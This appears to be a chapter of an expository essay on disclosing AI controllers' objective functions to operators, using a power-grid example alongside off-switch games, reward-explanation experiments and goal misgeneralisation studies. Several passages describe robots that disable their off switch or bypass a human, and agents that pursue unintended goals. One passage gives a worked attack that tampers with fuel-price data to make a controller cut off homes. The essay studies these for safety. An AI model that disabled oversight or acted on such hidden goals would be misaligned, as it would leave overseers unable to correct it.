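A loan applicant has a motive to game a lender's model because she wants approval whether or not she deserves it. A grid operator usually has no such motive, because the controller doesn't score her and her salary is the same whether or not it starts the reserve plant. Outsiders such as power companies that bid into an electricity market do have a motive, but they can use the weights only if someone publishes or leaks them. The gaming argument against showing operators the weights is therefore mostly about confidentiality.

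An operator has a motive to manipulate the controller's score if her bonus depends on it. Suppose the score falls when energy demand goes unserved. She could persuade a factory to shut down for the afternoon and record that it needed no power. The score would improve even though the factory still went without. Hiding the formula might delay this, but she could still learn by trial and error what raises her bonus. It would be simpler not to tie her bonus to the score.

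She might also use her knowledge to steer the controller with false data. In the heat wave, with *w* at $1,000, the controller compares $60,000 for running the reserve plant with $40,000 for leaving 20 MWh unserved. If she wants the plant running, she could report an expected shortfall of 41 MWh. That would raise the second figure to $61,000, and the controller would start the plant. Her reasons may be good, but other people would then have wrong data. She has less reason to do this if she can override the controller openly.

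Secrecy also has a drawback here, because an operator who cannot see the objective is in much the same position as Ghalme's applicants. Suppose the designers set *w* at $1,000 because they expected operators to step in whenever a shortage threatened a hospital. The designers were assuming that operators would know *w*, but an operator who thinks it is $10,000 won't be watching for such shortages.

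### A machine that does not know its objective

Gaming requires a fixed formula, and Stuart Russell has proposed doing without one. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he criticises the "standard model" of AI, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. He thinks people have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly in the real world. His alternative is the machine described earlier, which starts out unsure what people want and learns it from their behaviour.

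Russell accepts that uncertainty about an objective can be averaged into an ordinary objective function if the machine can never learn any more about what people want. Suppose a grid controller assigns equal probability to the operator's *w* being $1,000 or $10,000. In the heat wave, a controller using the average, $5,500, would compare $60,000 for the reserve plant with $130,000 for cutting customers off, and would start the plant. The uncertain controller would do the same if it couldn't ask anyone.

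If the uncertain controller can ask the operator for the weight, it starts the plant when the answer is $10,000, at a cost of $60,000. When the answer is $1,000, it leaves the energy unserved, which costs $40,000 by the operator's own standard. The expected cost is $50,000, compared with $60,000 without asking, so the question is worth $10,000. For a controller with a fixed weight of $5,500, asking has no value.

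An operator who saw only the average would therefore be misled, because nobody holds a weight of $5,500. She needs to see both possibilities, and which of them would change the controller's decision. Designers of such a machine still fix some things in advance, including its initial beliefs and its rule for learning from what people do. If the rule treats every failure to object as approval, the operator should know that, because the controller would count her silence as approval even when she is away from her desk.

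Russell and his colleagues formalise this idea as an assistance game, in which a person knows the payoffs and a robot must maximise them without knowing them at first. For years these games were too hard to solve at a useful scale. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes AssistanceZero, a system that helps people in the video game Minecraft, as the first scalable approach. AssistanceZero handles more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, so a display would have to summarise its beliefs about the person's goal heavily.

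Designers can also make a machine accept correction without relying on uncertainty. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi claims that a small, fixed set of utilities guarantees that an assistant will accept correction in a simple game with a person. The utilities are strictly ranked, so a lower one can never outweigh a higher one. Operators would have something definite to inspect, since the ranking would not change.

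### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives the best-known argument for Russell's approach. In the game, a robot can carry out a plan at once, switch itself off, or tell a human about the plan and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. The human knows how much the plan is worth to her, but the robot does not. Switching off is worth zero. The robot's goal is to do whatever is best for her.

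Suppose the plan is worth either +10 or −10, and the robot estimates a 60% chance that it is good. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10, or 2. If the robot waits and the human always decides correctly, she allows a good plan and stops a bad one. Waiting is then worth 0.6 × 10, or 6, so the robot has a reason not to disable its off switch.

Now let the human make the wrong decision 20% of the time. She allows the good plan with a probability of 0.6 × 0.8 and the bad one with a probability of 0.4 × 0.2, so waiting is worth 4.8 − 0.8, or 4. The comparison changes as the robot becomes more confident:

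| Robot's belief that the plan is good | Act at once | Wait for a human who never errs | Wait for a human who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 7.5 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 8 |

In this example, a robot that rates its plan as more likely good than bad will wait only if the human's error rate is no higher than the chance that the plan is bad. The limit is 40% when the robot is 60% confident in its plan, and 5% when it is 95% confident. A robot that is certain of its objective will defer only to a human who never errs, and even then it gains nothing by waiting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this last result in general. But they don't think a robot should always defer. For example, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch.

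The paper's own model of human error is milder, because people in it err mostly when little is at stake. Wängberg and colleagues extended the analysis to any beliefs and any kind of irrationality in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017). *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), like the original, concludes that if the human is only partly rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable the switch. But uncertainty may not be enough. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted and *The Veto Variable* (2026) stresses, a robot that can learn what the human wants in some other way may prefer to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

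The game supports showing operators the controller's plan and its likely consequences. An operator who doesn't understand what the controller is about to do will make more mistakes, and a controller of this type has less reason to wait for her if it predicts those mistakes. She also needs to know the controller's confidence and its estimate of how often she will be wrong. In the example, these two numbers determine whether the off switch will work, and neither would appear in a list of weights.

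### When the machine knows something the human does not

Hadfield-Menell's human knows everything relevant about the plan. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped this assumption. In their main example, a person wants an AI assistant to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. The assistant has some code that is either legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs for both of them:

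| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits for her, she learns nothing about the code. On version 1.0 the average payoff of running it is −1, so she refuses. On version 2.0 the average is +2, so she agrees. The expected payoff is 1.

They do best if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and waits only when it has modern code. The legacy code earns +3 or −1. When the assistant waits, she can infer that the code is modern, so she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4, or 1.75. An assistant with exactly the same goals as hers will therefore bypass her half the time, even though she is perfectly rational.

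Giving the human more information can never lower the payoff when both play optimally, but it can make the assistant defer less. Garber and colleagues show this with a variant that has three versions of the operating system. When the human sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always waits. When she sees the whole number, the assistant waits for one type of code and runs the other without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 1.33. She can now use whether the assistant asks as a clue, which works only if it doesn't always ask.

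Messages can have the same effect. If the assistant can tell her everything it has observed, it can always defer. In the file example, it would only have to say which type of code it has, and she would run the code in the two cases where it works, for an expected payoff of 2. But when the assistant has more to report than its messages can express, a slightly larger set of messages may make it defer less. Garber and colleagues prove that adding one possible message can turn an assistant that always defers into one that almost never does. The extra message makes a better joint plan possible, and that plan may require the assistant to act alone.

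The hidden information in these games is about the state of the world, such as the type of code. Both players have the same payoffs and know them. The results therefore don't show that disclosing an objective makes a machine less deferential, and they don't cover a controller whose objective differs from the operator's. They do show that knowing the objective isn't enough. The person in the file example knows the assistant's exact objective, and it still bypasses her because she cannot see the code. Similarly, a grid operator who knows *w* may be unable to judge a decision to cut off customers if only the controller has data showing a fault in the reserve plant.

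The result on messages also gives some reason to be careful with very brief displays. A single warning light is a limited message, and adding a second won't necessarily make a controller wait for its operator more often. It isn't clear how often this would matter in practice, because Garber and colleagues assume a single decision, free human feedback and a rational human, and they leave open whether their examples resemble common situations. They also studied a human who ignores what the assistant's request implies, which is probably closer to a busy operator. With such a human, more information can even lower the payoff.

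### Attackers and competitors

An attacker could use a power grid controller's objective function to find out what it protects least. Suppose the invented grid controller can start a reserve plant for $35,000, or spend $20,000 and leave 20 MWh unserved. With *w* at $1,000 per MWh, the second option scores $40,000, so the controller starts the plant. An attacker who knew this could tamper with the fuel price data to raise the plant's apparent cost by a little over $5,000, and the controller would cut off 20,000 homes instead. Without knowing *w*, the attacker would have to guess how large a change to make, and a large change is easier to notice.

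The usual reply comes from cryptography. Auguste Kerckhoffs, a Dutch linguist and cryptographer, argued in 1883 that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. By that standard, a controller is badly designed if the grid is safe only while nobody knows *w*. The grid's owner should check the price data against a second source or raise the weight. At a *w* of $10,000, the same attack would need a false increase of more than $185,000. In a 2016 passage that Ghalme and colleagues quote, Moritz Hardt and his co-authors made a similar point about classifiers, arguing that information leaks and that outsiders can often work out the rule from its decisions.

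However, Kerckhoffs's principle warns against relying on secrecy without recommending publication. It also works best for secrets that are easy to replace. A company can change a stolen password in a minute, but changing *w* also changes how the controller treats customers. Outsiders may find *w* harder to work out than a lending rule, because they can learn nothing about it from years of normal operation. Keeping it secret from the public could therefore delay an attacker for some time.

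This is a much weaker reason to hide the weight from operators. They can usually disconnect customers directly, so a malicious operator gains little from knowing it. Showing it to operators adds the risk that an intruder might read it on their screens, but an intruder with that access may be able to do more harm with the controls.

The trade-secret argument also depends on the audience. A vendor that has spent years tuning its weights has good reason to keep them from competitors, but it can show them to operators who agree to keep them confidential. Courts commonly treat such disclosure as compatible with trade-secret protection. The vendor takes some risk, because the operators work for its customer and might later work for a competitor. But operators need only the weights and constraints, so the vendor can withhold the training data, the source code and the methods that produced them.

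A vendor might instead disclose a range, as in Hikri and Rosenfeld's model. In the original heat wave, the controller cuts off customers if *w* is below $2,000, so an operator who knows that *w* is between $500 and $1,500 can predict what it will do. If the reserve plant costs $44,000 instead of $60,000, the threshold falls to $1,200 and she can no longer predict its choice from the range. The vendor could add a tool that takes her figures and reports the controller's choice without revealing the weight. But if she can enter any figures, she can find *w* by repeatedly halving the range, and the vendor will have to trust her to keep it confidential anyway.

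## Experiments: what people do with an objective they are shown

The case for disclosure depends partly on how well people use an objective once they have it. An operator who reads in the configuration file that *w* is $1,000 can multiply it by 20 MWh and work out what the controller will do in the heat wave. But operators may misread the weight, forget it, or be too busy to do the calculation. Researchers have run relevant experiments with paid online volunteers, reinforcement learning specialists and licensed nuclear crews. Few of these experiments showed an objective to one group and withheld it from another.

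### Learning an objective from examples

People can get a sense of a controller's objective without seeing a formula. Huang, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, tried to speed this up with a simulated self-driving car that chose its own demonstrations. They wanted people to understand the car's trade-offs well enough to predict what it would do in traffic they hadn't seen, even if they couldn't write down the equation.

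The car's objective was a weighted sum of five features: closeness to the other car, acceleration, change from its initial speed, turning, and distance from its goal. The weights have little visible effect on an empty road, where cautious and aggressive cars both stay in their lane at a steady speed. The researchers' program therefore searched 21,216 traffic situations for the ones from which a viewer would learn the most.

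To do that, it needed a model of the viewer. A perfectly logical viewer would rule out every set of weights for which the car's path wasn't exactly the best one, and for her a single example was enough. Huang and colleagues doubted that people are so exact. In their most successful alternative, the viewer rules out a set of weights only if it would have produced a noticeably different path. The model measures the difference as

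d = (1/*T*) Σ ‖s<sub>t</sub> − s′<sub>t</sub>‖

which is the average distance, over *T* moments, between the path she saw and the path the other weights would have produced. If *d* is above a threshold, she drops those weights.

The researchers recruited 191 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and kept the 161 who passed an attention check. Each person watched one set of examples. Then, for each of six new traffic situations, they picked which of four possible paths matched the car's style. Their score was their confidence, counted as positive when they were right and negative when they were wrong.

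Examples chosen for the less exact viewer worked significantly better than the single example chosen for the logical one. This somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the researchers picked the best of five viewer models after seeing the results. The number of examples made practically no difference. In a follow-up, 28 people who watched the car in eight randomly chosen situations did not do significantly worse than people who had seen the carefully chosen examples.

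The most important finding for operators is that one-sided examples can mislead. Some participants saw the car speed up and merge in front of another car, but never saw it slow down and merge behind. They tended to conclude that it always merged in front. When the test called for merging behind, they did worse than people who had seen no merging at all. The researchers then added examples until every manoeuvre appeared at least once. This version did beat the random examples, but the difference was barely significant (p = 0.049, with no correction for the number of comparisons).

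A grid operator who has seen the controller start the reserve plant in one emergency could easily make the same mistake and expect it to start the plant in the next.

*Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) added tests and corrections. In one of its two tasks, a delivery robot loses 1 point for every move and 3 points for crossing mud, and gains 3.5 for recharging its battery. It will therefore make a two-move detour to avoid mud, but will drive through the mud if the detour takes four moves. The researchers told their 206 online participants which features counted, but left them to infer the weights.

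One group only watched demonstrations. A second also took tests and saw the correct answers. A third did the same but received extra demonstrations and questions until they had corrected their mistakes. The typical number of demonstrations and tests was the same for all three groups. Everyone then predicted the robot's route in six new places, and the researchers measured regret, the number of points the predicted route would lose compared with the best one. Average regret was 0.42 for the first group, 0.29 for the second and 0.24 for the third. Only the difference between the first and third groups was statistically significant, and most of it came from the harder task, in which regret fell from 0.62 to 0.33.

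The groups did not differ significantly in how well they thought they understood the robot. So an operator's assurance that she understands her controller is weak evidence that she does. A short quiz on what the controller would do in a few awkward cases would be better evidence and, judging by these results, would probably also teach her something.

Neither experiment had a group that just read the weights. For the delivery robot, the line "crossing mud is as bad as making three extra moves" would have been enough. People who read that line would probably have done at least as well as people who sat through 11 demonstrations and tests.

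### Reading the function itself

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared a wide range of ways to explain a reward function, including direct disclosure, for functions with different numbers of features. Telling people the rewards directly was effective at every level of complexity. But understanding fell and workload rose as the number of features grew, and people who received all or nearly all of the information reported a higher workload.

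The next best method was abstraction, which replaces the details of a reward function with a simpler description. When the functions were complex, abstractions lowered people's workload, and people rated them higher. For AEMO's dispatch engine, an abstraction might be "it protects equipment before it protects supply". That leaves out the penalty factors of every other constraint, but an operator can remember it.

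Sanneman and Tucker (2024) automatically chose what an abstraction leaves out by using the information bottleneck, a technique that compresses a description while trying to keep whatever is useful for prediction. They ran experiments to relate people's workload to the complexity of an explanation, and their understanding to its distortion (how poorly the short version predicts the full one). With reliable measurements of these relationships, a designer could work out how much accuracy an operator loses when a display shrinks to a few words.

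*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) reports a more discouraging result and illustrates why even a tiny reward function can be hard to read. Suppose a self-driving car gets 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. Despite the seemingly severe crash penalty, a trip with a 10% chance of a crash scores an average of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the car would make the trip rather than stay parked. It would set off whenever the chance of a crash was below one in six. A passenger could therefore approve of all three numbers and still be appalled by how the car behaves.

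Their remedy is a score for how well a reward function agrees with a person's own ranking of outcomes. If there are no ties, it is

(pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Most people would rank the safe trip first, then staying parked, then the risky trip, then the crash. The car swaps the middle two. One of the six pairs is therefore in the wrong order, so the score is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A score of 1 would mean complete agreement.

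The researchers tested the score on 11 people who had done research in reinforcement learning. They used a small simulated world with food in one place and water in another. The agent should spend as little time hungry as possible, but it can't eat while it is thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. In each round, participants compared two reward functions and chose the one that better matched an expert's ranking of 12 recorded runs. They could look at the ranking and watch the recordings at any time.

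When participants saw only the two functions, they picked the one that trained the better agent 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and six of the 11 did no better than chance. Accuracy rose to 93% when they also saw the agreement scores, and to 95% when a chart was added to those. Average workload on a seven-point scale was 3.19 with the functions alone and 1.96 with the scores added. Most participants (64%) liked the functions-only condition least, and one wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen".

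The improvement is less impressive than it looks. The "expert" ranking came from the same measure that the researchers used to decide which agent was better, so the agreement score came close to giving participants the answer. Everyone saw the reward functions in every condition, so the experiment can't show whether seeing them helped. The 65% result still holds. The participants were specialists and the functions depended only on hunger and thirst, yet most participants could not reliably tell which function would work.

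Sanneman and Shah measured how well people understood a reward function. Muslimani and colleagues asked people to predict how an agent would behave after long training on one, which is much harder. A grid operator's task is closer in difficulty to the first, provided that someone has already listed her options and their costs, because she then needs one multiplication and one comparison.

A display could do that arithmetic for her. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) tested a similar display called reward bars, which split an agent's predicted future reward by type. In the heat wave, the bars would show $60,000 of fuel for using the reserve plant, and $20,000 of fuel plus $20,000 of unserved energy for cutting customers off. In the study, 124 non-experts in four groups examined an agent playing a simple strategy game. The groups saw reward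 bars, saliency maps (which highlight the parts of the game that most affect the agent's predictions), both, or neither. Only the people who saw both had significantly better mental models of the agent than the people who saw neither.

This result fits the earlier point that an objective is only part of what an operator needs to know, though a larger experiment might have detected a smaller benefit from the bars alone.

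### Naming what the robot does not know

A machine that learns its objective from people could also tell them which part it is unsure about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) tried this with a robot arm that carries a mug of coffee across a table. A person teaches the arm by guiding it by hand. If the mug passes close to a laptop in one demonstration and far from it in another, the robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or was just busy keeping the mug upright. The robot therefore looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, names them, and asks for more demonstrations.

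Twelve people took part in the study with a real robot arm. All knew the four goals, which were to keep the mug upright, close to the table, away from electronics and away from people. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot offered no guidance, performed its current best attempt, or named the feature it was unsure about. The researchers made sure it always named the right one.

They then measured how much the new demonstrations improved the robot's learned weights, on a scale where 1 is the full gap between the worst and best available paths. The weights improved by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. They got worse by 0.018 with no guidance and by 0.016 after the robot's own attempt. These changes are small, and the explanation wasn't the only cause of the gain. When the robot had named a feature, the learning program gave the new demonstrations more influence over that feature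 and less over the others. Without this adjustment, the weights got worse by 0.017 after an explanation, about the same as in the other conditions. When the researchers applied the adjustment to all three conditions, the differences between them were no longer significant.

The explanations did change what people paid attention to. Participants who heard the feature's name overwhelmingly reported working on it, while those who had watched the robot's attempt often worked on the wrong thing. Watching a robot fail seems to be a poor way to find out which of its weights is wrong, even with only four candidates. Workload did not differ significantly. Five people preferred the explanation, five preferred to see the attempt and two preferred no guidance.

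So disclosure helped here mainly because the robot's learning program took it into account. An operator who learns that a controller is unsure about *w* can give a more useful answer, but the controller has to treat it as an answer about *w*.

### Operators and the three-level model

The people in these experiments had nothing else to do. Operators have a plant or a fleet to run, and researchers in human factors (the study of how people work with machines) have spent years on what to put in front of them. The best-known framework is the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Jessie Chen and her colleagues developed for military systems. It sorts information into three levels:

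1. What the system is doing and trying to achieve, including its goals, plans and current status.
2. Why it is doing this, including its reasoning and the constraints it has considered.
3. What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is.

For the grid controller in the heat wave, a display at level 1 might read "minimising cost; reserve plant off". Level 2 would add that running the plant costs an extra $40,000, while the controller counts the unserved energy as only $20,000. Level 3 would add that 20,000 homes will lose power for an hour. The weight first appears at level 2 here, as part of the reasoning, so a designer could satisfy level 1 by naming the goals without showing how much one counts against another.

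Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) reviewed the experiments on this model in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* and concluded that it was too early to call the model validated. Performance improved with added levels in some experiments but not in others. Some results on trust were convincing, while others held only in particular blocks of the data. Effects on situation awareness, meaning the operator's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next, were small or absent, and changes in workload were mostly weak. Different research teams had also put the same kind of information at different levels, which makes their results hard to compare.

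A more basic problem is that an experiment comparing level 1 with levels 1 and 2 together cannot measure the value of showing goals, however consistent its results. The levels are cumulative, so participants who see the reasoning at level 2 also see the goals at level 1. The comparison can measure only what the reasoning adds. Skraaning and colleagues point out that a control group without the transparency information would have made a better test.

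Work on ships has a similar limitation. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that avoids collisions and groundings. Navigators already know the purpose of such a system, so the useful information is what it has detected and which way it plans to turn. Experiments in safety-critical fields tend to find that transparency helps when people supervise a system or judge its proposals, often without extra workload. But that benefit may come largely from seeing the system's reasoning and plan.

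### Nuclear control rooms

The most realistic experiments took place in full-scope simulators, which reproduce an entire nuclear control room. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three of these, all with licensed operating crews. Two of the three examined automation of individual components, such as controllers, protection systems and interlocks (which block an action until some condition holds). Making this automation visible appeared to improve the crews' performance.

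In the other experiment, the automation took over whole procedures, and dedicated displays showed what it was doing. The researchers could not reproduce the benefit. They advise designers not to assume that transparency works as well for automation that acts like an agent as it does for a valve controller.

There are at least two plausible reasons for the difference. An interlock follows a simple rule, and an operator who can see the rule can predict what the interlock will do. A program that runs a procedure takes many steps, and the point of each one depends on the state of the plant, so following the program is a separate task for the operator. The separate displays may also have drawn the crews' attention away from the plant. The experiment changed both the type of automation and how it was displayed, so it can't show which change was responsible.

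Skraaning and Jamieson's research also can't isolate the effect of showing goals, because its definition of transparency covers the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities and effects. A crew might have done better because a screen showed that a valve was closing, whether or not it also showed why. The encouraging results apply least to a controller that plans for a whole grid, because such a controller has more in common with the program that ran procedures than with an interlock.

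An obvious objection to showing operators more is that it could overload them. Skraaning and colleagues expect that displaying everything about an advanced automated system would almost certainly do so, and they cite a 2009 simulator experiment in which transparency distracted crews from their main tasks. They also give the example of electronic stability control, which corrects a skidding car without telling the driver much and saves thousands of lives a year. Reading its objective function would not help a driver in a skid. But keeping automation out of sight works only if the operator never has to step in, and designers can misjudge that, as Boeing did with a flight-control system on the 737 MAX.

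In Sanneman and Shah's experiments, direct information about rewards raised workload but was still the most effective explanation. Overload is a good argument against putting 36 pages of penalty factors on a control-room screen, but a weak one against letting operators study those pages in training, where they can handle a higher workload. During an emergency, they could then see only the one or two relevant weights.

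### When weights hide mistakes

A harder objection is that people who can see how a model works may become worse at catching its errors. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues found this in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), a series of preregistered experiments with 3,800 participants. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a statistical model that used either two features or eight. Some saw a "clear" model, which displayed the number it multiplied each feature by. Others saw a black box, which displayed the same features and the predicted price but not the multipliers.

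People who saw the clear model with two features were better at working out what it would predict, but they did not follow its predictions noticeably more closely. People who saw the clear model were also less likely to notice and correct its large mistakes, such as its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The researchers thought information overload was the likely cause. People looking at a row of multipliers may have overlooked how odd the apartment was.

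This is the strongest experimental evidence against showing operators the weights, because the weights are exactly what the display added. The same people got better at predicting the machine and worse at supervising it, contrary to the common assumption that someone who can predict a machine will be good at supervising it.

However, the price model in that experiment was estimating a fact, not expressing what anybody wants, and it went wrong because the apartment was unusual. In the heat wave example, the weight itself is the mistake, and hiding it could hardly help the operator notice that it is too low. The result does apply to errors in the data. An operator who is checking that $40,000 is less than $60,000 may not ask whether the reserve plant really costs $60,000, so she could miss that an attacker had tampered with the fuel prices.

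Later work suggests that the form of the explanation matters. Helena Vasconcelos and her colleagues, in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), argued that people decide whether an explanation is worth the effort of checking. They gave people mazes to solve with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Explanations reduced over-reliance (accepting the system's wrong answers) when they made checking an answer much easier than solving the maze. A row of multipliers doesn't make an apartment's price much easier to check, but an operator can quickly check "cutting off 20,000 homes to save $40,000" against her own judgement.

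The online volunteers were not trained operators, but this is a weak argument for disclosure. Licensed nuclear crews gained no detectable benefit from transparent procedure automation, so training alone doesn't guarantee that people will use the information on a display.

### How much of this is about objectives?

Most of these experiments varied something other than whether people could see an objective.

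| Study | What differed between conditions | Did only some people see the objective? |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Which examples of driving people watched | No, nobody saw the weights |
| Lee and colleagues | Tests, corrections and extra demonstrations | No, everyone knew the features and nobody saw the weights |
| Sanneman and Shah | The type of explanation and the number of features | Yes, some explanations gave the rewards directly |
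| Muslimani and colleagues | Agreement scores and a chart | No, everyone saw the functions |
| Anderson and colleagues | Reward bars and saliency maps | Partly, since the bars showed predicted rewards by type |
| Merker and colleagues | What the robot revealed before a lesson | Partly, since it named one doubtful feature |
| Skraaning and Jamieson | Transparency as a whole | Goals were one item among several |
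| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | Visible multipliers and the number of features | The multipliers belonged to a prediction, not an objective |

Only Sanneman and Shah's experiments test direct disclosure of a reward function against the alternatives, and their results favour it. But they measured understanding, not whether a plant operator would step in at the right moment. The case for showing operators an objective function therefore rests more on calculations in examples like the heat wave than on experiments. The case against has no stronger experimental support, because the apartment study did not involve an objective and the nuclear study did not separate goals from everything else.

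The experiments are more useful as a guide to how to disclose. A bare formula is a poor choice, because specialists did badly with one. It would be better to express the weight as a choice the operator can recognise, such as "will cut customers off rather than pay more than $1,000 per MWh to keep them connected". Her training should include cases above and below that threshold, because people who see only one side draw the wrong conclusion. She might predict what the controller will do when it costs $900 to keep 1 MWh supplied, and then when it costs $1,100. If she gets either wrong, she has misunderstood the weight, even if she feels confident.

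A direct test would be fairly easy to design. Two groups of licensed operators would run the same simulated grid with the same plans and predictions on their screens, but only one group would see the weights in the controller's objective function. In some emergencies a weight would be badly wrong, and in others the weights would be right but a sensor reading or a price would be false. The researchers would count how often each group stepped in. If the group that saw the weights caught more of the bad weights but missed more of the false readings and prices, designers could compare the two effects when deciding whether to show the objective.

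## Do trained systems pursue the objective that was written down?

The experiment just proposed assumes that the controller acts on the weights in its objective function. Ordinary optimisation software does, unless it has a bug, but a trained neural network may never calculate a score. Engineers use the specified objective to grade the network during training, and the network then runs the grid without it. An operator who reads in the documentation that *w* is $10,000 learns how the engineers graded the controller, which is useful, but this may not tell her what the controller will do in a heat wave.

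### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent to play it in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The only reward was 10 points for getting the coin, which in training was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers then moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

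The reward function was correct. On every training level, "get the coin" and "run to the right" earned the same points, so nothing in the training could favour one over the other, and running right was apparently easier to learn. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent in a new situation keeps its skills but uses them for something other than the specified objective.

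The agent's score can hide this. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, an agent trained on 100,000 levels picked up the coin in 59.13% of the test levels. A baseline agent managed 55.50%, and the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at dodging monsters and lava. An operator who saw only the first figure might conclude that the agent was pursuing the coin but often failed to reach it.

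To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues also built levels in which it could pass straight through the end wall. It did so all 114 times it got there, which suggests that its goal was to move right, not to reach the wall. But the critic, a second component trained in the same run to estimate how many points lie ahead, had learned a different wrong target. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, and a visible coin made no noticeable difference to them.

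Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent ask a supervisor for help. This improved its performance, but with methods that used its internal state to decide when to ask, the agent asked only after it had gone wrong. Their investigation suggests the internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. If so, no display could have shown an operator how much the agent valued coins.

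Another of Langosco's experiments looks closer to what could happen in a control room. The agent earned points for opening chests, and each chest took one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was sensible. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although half of them were useless. A battery controller trained in years of scarce power might likewise keep filling its batteries long after power had become plentiful.

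### How rare the telling cases can be

More varied training largely fixes the failure in CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues found that agents did much better when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level later found them anywhere in it.

Training out the wrong goal can be harder than that. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of training levels in which the right and wrong goals call for different actions. With standard training, the wrong goal persisted in two of the three small worlds until that share reached about 10%. In the third, about 1% was enough.

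They also proved that training can leave a wrong goal in place when the levels that would reveal it are rare. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and training stops once the agent is within some small distance of the best average score. If the share of those levels is no larger than that distance, an agent can pursue the wrong goal on all of them and still count as fully trained.

The same arithmetic applies to the grid. Suppose engineers train a network on simulated days with *w* at $10,000, and one day in 1,000 brings a heat wave in which the network should spend $60,000 on the reserve plant. The plant should stay off on every other day. A network that has learned never to start the plant does $160,000 worse than it should on the hot day, an average of $160 a day. If fuel costs $2 million a day, the fault adds less than 0.01% to the total, and training could easily end before correcting it.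 The documentation would correctly list *w* as $10,000, but the controller would act as if it were below $2,000.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose training the agent on the levels it handles worst, as measured by regret, which is how far its score falls short of the best achievable. A second program searches for these levels. An agent that ignored the heat wave would then face heat waves until it stopped ignoring them. In theory, an agent that comes within ε of the smallest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best score on any mixture of levels. The method prevented the wrong goal in many cases where standard training did not. In the world with keys and chests, though, one version did worse than standard training because it estimated the best achievable score from the agent's own poor past results. The method also requires engineers to put the rare emergency in the simulator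 and score it correctly.

Systems trained in several rounds can also keep preferences from earlier rounds. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach one coloured shape in a maze, such as a red cross. They then trained copies to reach a different shape, and tested which of two objects each agent chose in new mazes. Across 108 agents, the researchers fitted scores to some of each agent's choices, and these scores predicted its other choices about 90% of the time, though nothing in the training required such consistency. What the agents had learned to value in the first round persisted after the second, even when it had no part in the second objective.

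Using a larger set of 298 agents, Brown and Young built a model that partly predicts an agent's preferences from its training history. A version that used only the last round of training was less accurate. The experiments used only toy mazes and one type of network, with one run for each training history. If larger systems behave similarly, a developer who discloses only the final objective omits relevant information and should list the earlier objectives too.

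Large language models, the programs behind chatbots, show signs of similar effects. They are trained first to predict text and then to follow instructions. *Emergent Misalignment* (Betley and colleagues, *Nature*, January 2026) found that training such models on the narrow task of writing insecure code led them to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, warns that training on people's feedback may reward answers that look correct over completing the task. Even a small difference of this kind can have large effects over a long series of actions before anyone notices it.

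### Is there an objective to disclose?

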